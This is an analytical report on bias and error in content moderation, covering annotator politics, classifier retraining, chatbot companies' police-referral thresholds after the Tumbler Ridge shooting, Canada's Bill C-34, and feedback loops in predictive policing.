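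In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten items it had removed the previous month, when it was removing millions a day, may have been removed by mistake. The estimate covers many kinds of violation and doesn't show how many of the mistakes involved political speech. Meta published it while arguing for looser rules, shortly before Donald Trump, who had accused the company of censorship, took office. The company then cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations, and later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%.

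### Groups that break the rules at different rates

A platform accused of bias can reply that one group breaks its rules more often. A team led by Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper on 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags for Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election. The Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended by the following summer. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, and this remained true when politically balanced panels, or panels of Republicans alone, judged which sites were trustworthy. Unequal suspensions are therefore not enough to prove bias, but the team could not show that Twitter was neutral because they couldn't see why it had suspended each account.

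A simple calculation supports the platform's reply. Suppose two movements each publish 10,000 posts, of which 5% break the rules in the first movement and 1% in the second. A classifier that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts in both movements will flag 590 posts from the first and 278 from the second.

| | First movement | Second movement |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 500 | 100 |
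| Violations caught | 400 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 190 | 198 |
| All flags | 590 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 71% |

The first movement can rightly complain that it gets twice as many flags, and the second that most of its flags are mistakes. But a harmless post from either movement has the same 2% chance of being flagged. This chance, the false positive rate, is the fairest single comparison for the people who wrote harmless posts.

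This calculation depends on accurate labels of which posts broke the rules. If annotators mistake one side's sarcasm for threats, those harmless posts will count as violations and the figures won't show the bias. Sap and colleagues faced this problem in 2019, when they assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another and noted that checking this would require deep knowledge of the communities. Having people of different politics label the same posts, as Mosleh and Rand did with news sites, makes such an assumption less risky.

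### Changing the labels

The first remedy is to recruit annotators with varied politics and record who gave each answer. A company can survey applicants briefly about their views, then send every text to a balanced panel, as Sap and colleagues did with their six ratings per post. When the panel splits along party lines, a supervisor can review the text and the wording of the rule. The company should also give annotators relevant context, such as the writer's dialect or whether a phrase is a common chant.

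This costs more, because most datasets use three to five ratings per text and don't screen for politics. It also requires annotators to disclose their views to an employer, which could be dangerous in some countries. The gains are less clear. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford University built a system that lets a moderator choose the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators. The juries that moderators chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, so the choice of annotators matters, but this doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

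The second remedy is to keep annotators' disagreement in the training data. If three of five annotators call the pensioner's suggestion to burn down parliament a threat, a majority vote gives it the same label as a bomb warning on which all five agree. The company can instead store every vote and train the model to predict each annotator's answer, or the share who would call the text a threat. The pensioner's message would then score near 0.6 and the bomb warning near 1, and the system could send messages with intermediate scores to a person.

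Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the version that predicts each annotator separately. In their 2022 study of seven labelling tasks, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority votes, and its uncertainty matched annotators' disagreement more closely. They did not measure its effect on political speech. The approach needs enough reviewers to handle the middle cases. It can also miss threats, because if annotators split over a real but veiled threat, the model will score it lower than a majority vote would have, and a company with a high threshold may not catch it.

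### Changing the examples

The third remedy deals with the words themselves, and Dixon and colleagues measured its effect. They went through these steps:

1. They listed common identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.
2. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they added harmless text until the share of toxic examples matched the rest of the data. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tended to be short.
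3. They took the new text, 4,620 examples in all, from Wikipedia articles, and checked 1,000 by hand. Raters confirmed 99.5% of them as harmless.
4. They trained a second model with 4,620 random examples from Wikipedia articles, to make sure that any improvement didn't come merely from having more data.

They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", with different identity terms filled in. Their measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across the terms dropped by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while random text made it slightly worse. A similar measure for missed toxic sentences fell from 36.73 to 30.73, so the misses also became more even. The model's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

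That improvement takes little work, but most of the unevenness remained, and the method helps only with words that somebody has listed. Encyclopedia articles are also calmer than political arguments. For a harm classifier, a team could usefully add harmless texts that sound dangerous, such as a chant, a sarcastic post about a minister, a news report that quotes a threat, or an obituary that calls the dead man a martyr. But if the team adds only harmless examples, the model may learn that such words are always safe and miss someone who uses them while planning an attack.

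*TWGuard* tested a way to reduce that risk. Researchers at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom had an uncensored language model write harmful variations on 882 harmless prompts. People checked the results and kept 633, which forced the classifier to learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects. When training sets had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, adding these variations cut the false positive rate from 1.7% to 0.9%, but the share of unsafe prompts caught also fell, from 97.7% to 96.2%.

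The fourth remedy is review by people who know how speakers use the language. This would have helped with "shaheed", with Palestinian Arabic and with the Iranian slogan. A company needs to identify each text's dialect, send the text to someone who speaks it, and then use the reviewers' decisions to retrain the model. The Taiwanese researchers drew on real prompts and forum posts from Taiwan and had at least two people label each of about 2,900 difficult examples. They used the resulting data to adapt Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta.

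*TWGuard* reports that, on 665 test prompts, the share of unsafe prompts caught rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, which cut misses from 58 to about eight. The false positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, or from 14 false alarms to about one. The original model had often missed abuse phrased as a casual question, a common phrasing in Taiwanese internet slang. Better local data reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do.

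The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the result partly measures how well the model learned one team's judgment. The model also improved on a separate public test, but by less. Local politics can also affect how local reviewers label speech. A Taiwanese reviewer can recognise an ordinary joke about the president, but reviewers in a country where criticising the king is a crime may have good reason to mark such criticism as harmful, however well they understand it.

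## Reporting thresholds, base rates and the pressure that follows an attack

However well a company labels its training data, someone still has to decide how alarming a conversation must be before the company calls the police. A mass shooting in Canada in 2026 put OpenAI under heavy pressure to report more users, and parliament there is now considering a bill about the same decision.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

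In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence to the chatbot, and about a dozen employees reviewed what she had written, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). After internal debate, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. It had concluded that the account did not meet its standard for referrals, which the Canadian law professor Michael Geist gives in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

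On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself. Outsiders still can't easily judge how close OpenAI's decision was. The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) that British Columbia's privacy office asked the company in February about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply. The office ordered it to do so in September, and the company is now fighting the order in court.

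Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and complained afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change its practices.

OpenAI replied in a letter that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. It said that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. Global News asked when the change had taken effect and got no answer, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI loosened its criteria before the killings or because of them. Solomon wanted the company to go further, and in March he asked it to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the Royal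 Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

OpenAI's promise about that one account is little help in judging the new criteria, because they also apply to every other account with similar content. Reporting every user who described gun violence in much the same way in June 2025 might have been sensible if there were 50 of them, but if there were 50,000, the police would have had little chance of picking out the one who went on to kill. OpenAI hasn't said which figure is closer.

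### Referrals since the shooting

Rijo notes that when OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria raised the number.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have led to the detention of a man who posed no danger, because of what he had typed. His release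 doesn't show which, since a court can free a dangerous man before trial.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans for violence. It has also added milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company may pause an account after several such chats.

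Anthropic has also referred at least one user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), citing a local news station, describes a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and reported it. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary.

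If the report is accurate, she named a place, a method and herself as the attacker, which is far more than the pensioner in the earlier example did. Anthropic's decision is easy to defend on those facts. But the felony is the threat itself, so a conviction wouldn't show that she would have carried it out. A company that counted arrests or charges as proof of accurate referrals would therefore overstate how many attacks it had prevented. The case also shows that a referral can go to the institution the user was angry at, since the sheriff announced what she had said.

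### A worked example

No company has published the error rates needed to calculate how many harmless people a system like this reports. The example below uses invented figures, except for the number of users, which OpenAI put at 1.2 billion a week in September 2026.

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and report 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones.

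| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Users in one week | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,080 | about 1.2 million |
| Passed on by reviewers | 972 | about 60,000 |

Before review, fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. Reviewers throw out 95% of the false flags, but still only about 1.6% of the resulting referrals are correct. For half of the referrals to be correct without missing any more attackers, the detector and reviewers together could refer only one harmless user in about 1.2 million.

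OpenAI's real process must be far more selective than this hypothetical one, because 200 referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. That count doesn't show how many of the referrals are correct. If the invented rate of attackers were true, even 15 correct referrals would cover little more than 1% of the attackers.

Suppose that 5% of users, or 60 million people, are angry about politics but harmless, apart from a tiny number of attackers. The detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them and still flags 0.1% of everyone else. The angry political users then account for 300,000 of 1.44 million false flags, or about 21%. If reviewers treat all flags alike and pass on 5% of the false ones, they report 15,000 of these users to the police in a week. If reviewers are also more suspicious of political anger and pass on 10% of this group's false flags, the number doubles to 30,000 and the group's share of wrongful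 referrals rises to about 34%.

These errors also add up over time. If each week's false flags fell on people at random, the detector would flag about 23% of the angry political users at least once in a year, compared with 5% of other harmless users. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would be flagged, but each of them more often.

A company could reply that attackers are more common among angry political users. Suppose half of the 1,200 attackers are in that group. About 0.18% of the detector's flags on the group would then be correct, nearly four times the rate for everyone else, though almost all flags on both groups would be wrong. A harmless member of the group would still be five times as likely to be flagged as a harmless user outside it. The company could therefore truthfully report that its flags on political users were its most precise,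 even though harmless protesters could rightly complain of unequal treatment.

### How well people and tools predict violence

The 90% detection rate in the example is generous by the standards of psychiatry. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh. They matched 357 patients whom clinicians thought might become violent with 357 who had raised no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. The clinicians' judgement was better than chance overall, though not for women, and it missed many violent patients.

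Structured tools, which score a person on a list of risk factors, do somewhat better. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. The tools designed to predict violence flagged about 92% of the people who were later violent, but also about 64% of those who were not. About 41% of the people flagged were later violent, and the share was that high largely because violence was common in these groups. Among 1.2 billion chatbot users, the same error rate would flag some 768 million harmless people. Fazel and colleagues concluded that such tools were better at identifying low-risk people than future offenders.

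Most of this research concerns ordinary assaults over months or years. Mass attacks are much rarer but tend to leave more traces. A 2018 FBI study examined 63 people who carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. More than half had told somebody they intended to commit violence, and among those whose planning the FBI could date, about three-quarters had planned for at least a week. This is the best argument for looking at chatbot conversations, because a company may see planning that no clinician would. But the study looked only at attackers, so it can't show how many people talk the same way and never hurt anyone, and anyone setting a referral rule also needs that figure.

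### Why the threshold tends to fall

When a company fails to report someone who later kills, the public usually hears about it. The victims are identified, and reporters and lawyers look for the chat logs. Reporting a harmless protester draws less attention. The police may keep the message on file or make a short visit, and the protester may never learn that a chatbot company was involved. Even a protester who finds out can describe only one case, which looks like an isolated mistake.

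The pressure on a company after an attack can be one-sided, as it was for OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. By September 2026, witnesses to the shooting had filed 30 new lawsuits, adding to those from victims and families. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, gave the plaintiffs his government's full support and called the company's withdrawal from mediation "disgraceful". Later that month, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. A person whom a company wrongly refers to the police would have to find out about the referral before suing over it.

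Correct decisions are also hard to see. A company gets no credit for dismissing a harmless rant, and it can seldom prove that an attack it stopped would have happened. Executives who set the threshold therefore hear mainly about missed attackers. Each one is a reason to lower the threshold, and little prompts them to raise it again. Angry political messages are especially likely to be reported when the threshold drops, because so many of them fall just below it.

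This pressure has a rational basis, since eight people died and most people would accept some mistaken police visits to prevent that. But false flags also make it harder to stop attackers. In the example, police would have to find 972 real referrals among 60,000 false ones every week, and officers who find that nearly every referral is false soon stop taking them seriously. A referral also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, as Axel Rudakubana's three referrals to Prevent showed.

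### Earlier reporting or more transparency

Families and officials who want earlier reporting have a strong case. OpenAI had already read the messages and thought them serious enough for a ban, so calling the police would have involved no new surveillance. The company also couldn't find out whether the user had access to a gun or whether the local police already knew her, both of which a police force can often check within a day. On this view, a company should report a worrying case to the police because it can't resolve the case itself. Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, which would also take the decision away from individual companies.

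Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report to police would have been better, but thinks people should judge OpenAI on its procedures and whether it followed them. He warns that lower thresholds could expose users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch them more closely. The same reasoning would also apply to the emails, text messages and documents that tech companies handle. He wants companies to disclose their standards and publish yearly totals of their reports to police. If those standards prove too strict, he wants the government to develop uniform ones.

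In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The provincial privacy office is separately investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its replies could influence a user's behaviour. The documents it has demanded would give a public body the facts about this case without setting a new reporting threshold for everyone else.

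Geist doesn't object to reporting a credible, imminent threat, and few people on the other side want every violent fantasy reported to the police. They differ mainly over the cases in between, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are. That is a good reason to publish the numbers before lowering the threshold any further, though a family that has lost a child can fairly object to the delay.

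### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced its online safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), on 10 June. It would set up a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and impose duties on large social media services and chatbots.

Section 51 covers crisis support and does not mention the police. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation. It must then direct the user to a suitable, currently available crisis service where they can interact with a human.

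Section 17 of the bill requires the Commission to write guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information to send and how, but the bill does not order a company to report anyone. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording is broad. Canadian courts treat reasonable suspicion as a matter of possibility rather than probability, and here the suspicion only has to be of a risk, which need not be imminent.

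The pensioner wrote that "somebody" should burn the parliament down, which expresses no intention of his own, so section 51 would probably not require the chatbot to offer him a crisis line. Oddly, a cautious company might well still find grounds to suspect a risk under section 17. The Commission could prevent this with narrow guidelines, and it must take freedom of expression, equality and privacy into account when writing them.

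Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless something detects it, so in practice section 51 calls for a classifier on every conversation. The bill also exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with chatbots, so these duties would apply to a sentence typed to a chatbot even if the same sentence would be exempt in a private message to a friend.

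The bill protects expression less for chatbots than for social media. A social media company need not adopt measures against harmful content that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", and the Commission must consider whether its measures discriminate. The chatbot provisions contain neither safeguard. Even the discrimination rule would do little for dissenters, because it relies on the Canadian Human Rights Act, which doesn't list political belief as a protected ground. The fines also encourage companies to be cautious. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum penalty for breaking the rules at C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences.

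The bill would meet part of Geist's request for transparency. Each company must give the Commission a safety plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for notifying police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. It must also publish the plan, but without those circumstances or anything else about the notifications that could prejudice an investigation. Outside researchers can't see the circumstances either. The bill doesn't require companies to report how many notifications proved unfounded, although later regulations could.

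Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. Much will depend on regulations that don't exist yet. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), government MPs defended leaving dozens of key issues to those regulations. One AI safety advocate in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details.

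On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a House of Commons committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister in charge, cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony, and his party's majority lets him decide which amendments pass. The main arguments have been about the definition of hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so the police guidelines may get little scrutiny before a vote.

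### Separate thresholds for help and for police

A company can set a low threshold for offering help, since a mistake would only briefly irritate a harmless user, and a much higher one for calling the police. OpenAI's rules already distinguish suicide risk from violence in this way, and the company has announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person the company can alert when they may need support. Companies could respond to violent talk in similar steps, starting with a question from the chatbot and moving on to a crisis line, a paused account and a second review a week later.

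The danger is in cases that meet the threshold for a ban but not the one for a police report. In June 2025 OpenAI chose a ban, which is severe but doesn't protect potential victims. A possible attacker learns from a ban that someone has noticed, and the company can no longer see what that person does next. If a company decides a case is serious enough for a ban, it should at least have to record why the case isn't serious enough to report to the police.

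### Evidence of intent or preparation

Requiring a stated intention or a concrete step towards violence before reporting a user to the police would protect most people who are only angry about politics. The woman in Florida would have met the requirement, if the allegations are true, and the pensioner would not. Whether Van Rootselaar would have met it depends on what she wrote, because a scenario about gun violence can be a plan or a short story. Under a strict rule, her account might again have gone unreported.

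Canadian law has a strict test for disclosing a danger that does not require a stated date. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), an accused man had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger despite lawyer-client confidentiality. The judges looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a risk of death or serious injury, and imminence. They said that a threat made in a passing fit of anger will usually not be enough, but a clear vow to kill someone on leaving prison three years later might be. A chatbot company could apply the same test, which would let reviewers act on a threat with no stated time, as OpenAI now does, but still give them a reason to dismiss an outburst on the night of a pension cut.

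### Two independent reviewers

In the worked example, suppose that two reviewers must agree before a referral, and that each errs at the same rate as before, independently of the other. False referrals fall from 60,000 to 3,000 a week, and precision rises from 1.6% to about 23%. But the reviewers miss 97 more attackers, because a real case is now referred only if both flag it.

That improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both have the same training and view of angry protesters, the second will tend to approve what the first approved. If the second reviewer approves half of the first one's false referrals, 30,000 remain and precision is below 3%. A company can make the errors more independent by hiding the first decision and choosing reviewers with different politics or from different regions. It should also send split decisions to a third person quickly, since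 a real attacker may act within hours. About a dozen employees looked at the Tumbler Ridge account, but adding people doesn't ensure independent judgments, because a confident speaker can sway the rest once they discuss a case.

### Counting the referrals that proved unfounded

The most useful missing figure is the number of referrals that turned out to be unfounded. Unfounded referrals are less visible than missed threats, and publishing the number would give executives a reason to raise a threshold as well as to lower it. With about 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI or an outside body could follow up nearly every one.

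Counting only arrests could mislead. A referral that leads to no arrest may have been a false alarm, or the police visit may have prevented an attack, and an arrest may be only for what someone said or wrote. It would be better to publish counts for several outcomes, such as police finding a weapon or a plan, arranging medical help, or finding nothing of concern. Police would have to report these outcomes to the company and may refuse to do so during an investigation, so the figures might arrive a year late.

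Companies should also check a random sample of the cases they dismissed. Otherwise a company could improve its record by referring fewer people, and nobody would notice the attackers it had missed until one of them acted.

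## Feedback loops in predictive policing

A company that reviews only the conversations it flagged learns nothing about the ones it missed. Police forces have the same problem when they use predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Officers patrol the places in the forecast and record the offences they find, and the software uses those records to make the next forecast. Offences on streets without patrols may go unrecorded. The software can therefore rate a district as dangerous mainly because police were already patrolling it.

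### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this idea on Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug crime without police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many of these simulated residents used illegal drugs.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

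Lum and Isaac then ran the city's drug crime records through an algorithm that the company PredPol had published. The algorithm is based on earthquake science. Each recorded crime raises the predicted risk in the same place for a while, as a tremor raises the risk of aftershocks. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral. For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which parts of the city the algorithm would have picked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been in the targeted areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

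So far the algorithm had only repeated a pattern in the records. To test whether it would strengthen the pattern, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the places it had already targeted. Lum and Isaac argue that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

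One objection is that the survey locates drug users at home, while police may arrest them elsewhere. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group behind the study, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map of drug use being right. However, the result relies on the assumed 20% figure, and no real officer followed these predictions.

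### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why the loop forms. In the model, one police officer covers two districts, A and B.

1. An urn holds one red ball for each crime on record in A and one black ball for each crime on record in B.
2. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back.
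3. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the patrols don't even out over time. They settle at a split that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends the officer to A nine days in ten.

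Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B about 52% of the time, but Ensign and colleagues prove that under the urn model the officer ends up going to B every day. B supplies 52% of the new balls when the urn is evenly split, 62% when B has 60% of the balls, and 91% when B has 90%. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the old ones, so on average its share of the urn keeps rising.

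The proof describes the very long run. If the urn followed its average path from an even start, with crime rates of 10% and 11%, B would need tens of billions of recorded crimes to reach 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime. B's share would grow much faster if the rates were further apart, or if old records dropped out so that each new one counted for more.

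Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 balls. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate software that discards old crime records. The estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with more recorded crime. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there moved towards 100%.

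Reports from the public weaken the loop, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports count as much as the crimes that patrols discover, the model predicts that the busier Oakland area will eventually get about 60% of patrols, which is still slightly wrong. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, an assumption that fails if people in one district distrust the police.

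### Correcting for where police looked

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to give less weight to a crime found in a place that gets many patrols. If police go to A 90% of the time, the system throws away 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Over 1,000 days, the two districts in the example would produce these records:

| | District A | District B |
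|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added | 9 | 9.9 |

In the raw records, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B. In the corrected ones, the ratio is the true one of 10 to 11. Discarding records wastes data, so a police force could instead keep them all and give each one less weight as the number of patrols rises. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people were more likely to be sampled than others.

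The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulations, each covering a year. The uncorrected forecasts swung widely and didn't settle at the right ratio, while the corrected ones stayed around it but were still noisy.

The method assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise. If officers search more people in district A than in district B, A will still look worse. Weighting also can't recover data from a district that police never visit, so every district needs some patrols.

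### What a field trial found in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined real arrests instead of simulated ones. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day, random assignment determined whether the algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and officers didn't know which had chosen them.

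The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts', either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

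The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It can't show that either was fair, because both may have sent officers into the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they did not test whether the arrests themselves were biased. The trial also couldn't isolate a feedback loop, because days using the algorithm and days using the analysts' maps alternated within the same divisions.

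The type of data matters even more. The Los Angeles system learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report. Lum and Isaac used drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the urn model predicts roughly this difference. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

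Forecasts based on reported crime can still fall unevenly across neighbourhoods. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real PredPol forecasts and found that they fell more often on poorer neighbourhoods and on those with more Black and Latino residents. The journalists couldn't tell whether police patrols followed the forecasts or whether officers made any arrests because of them.

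### Chicago's list of people

Predictive policing software can do more direct harm when it scores people rather than streets. From 2012, the Chicago police used a series of models called the Strategic Subject List, meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, evaluated the first version of the list. That version estimated who was likely to become a homicide victim by counting how often police had arrested a person together with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of the victim. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and left local commanders to decide what to do. Most commanders simply told officers to contact the people listed.

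Over the following year, the people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than a comparison group with similar records. But they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The department explained that after a shooting, officers looked through this list of likely victims for suspects.

This can create a loop even if every arrest is justified. Officers who start with the list will solve more shootings by people on it than by people who aren't, and the arrests then make the list look accurate. Saunders and colleagues could not show that this happened. Only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group, and the difference may just mean that the programme caught more of the guilty. The programme did little to find victims, since only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

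Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score in July 2018, because the model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including for minor offences. Someone with a gunshot wound and no arrests got no score. The model counted arrests even when they ended in acquittal or dropped charges, and one version also counted drug arrests and supposed gang membership.

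The scores then spread through the system that had produced them. Any officer could look them up, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The sheriff's office, prosecutors and the mayor's office also received some. A person officially warned because of a score could face harsher charges if later arrested. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but by the department's own count, 16.3% were confirmed members.

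People also kept their scores even if they had gone four years without another arrest, because the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. It shut the programme down in November 2019. The inspector general did not measure a feedback effect, but the advisory documents most of the parts of one: arrests raised scores, scores influenced how police and prosecutors treated people, and the scoring did not distinguish arrests that held up in court from those that didn't.

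### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. According to the force, it scored people on evidence of violence and weapons offences and on police intelligence, and graded each of them red, amber or green. Officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that someone belonged to a gang before adding them.

In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Metropolitan Police was running its gangs database unlawfully. ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* accepts that the database had a valid purpose but faults it for not properly separating victims from offenders. According to the enforcement notice, quoted in SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), the guidance for scoring people counted being a victim of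 gang violence as part of their crime history. Some officers assumed that anyone who had been a victim more than once had links to a gang.

The force also shared the whole database, unedited, with many outside bodies, which could have undermined the rule about multiple sources. If a housing office sees a teenager listed in the Matrix as a gang member and later reports a concern about him, the police may count their own suspicion as independent confirmation. The ICO did not report a case of this, but sharing on that scale makes it hard to rule out.

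The police argued that the Matrix saved lives. They followed 7,000 people who had been on it and found that offending rose before people were added, fell sharply while they were on it and kept falling after they were removed. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because police add people when their offending is at its worst, and most young offenders offend less as they get older. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show how much the Matrix contributed.

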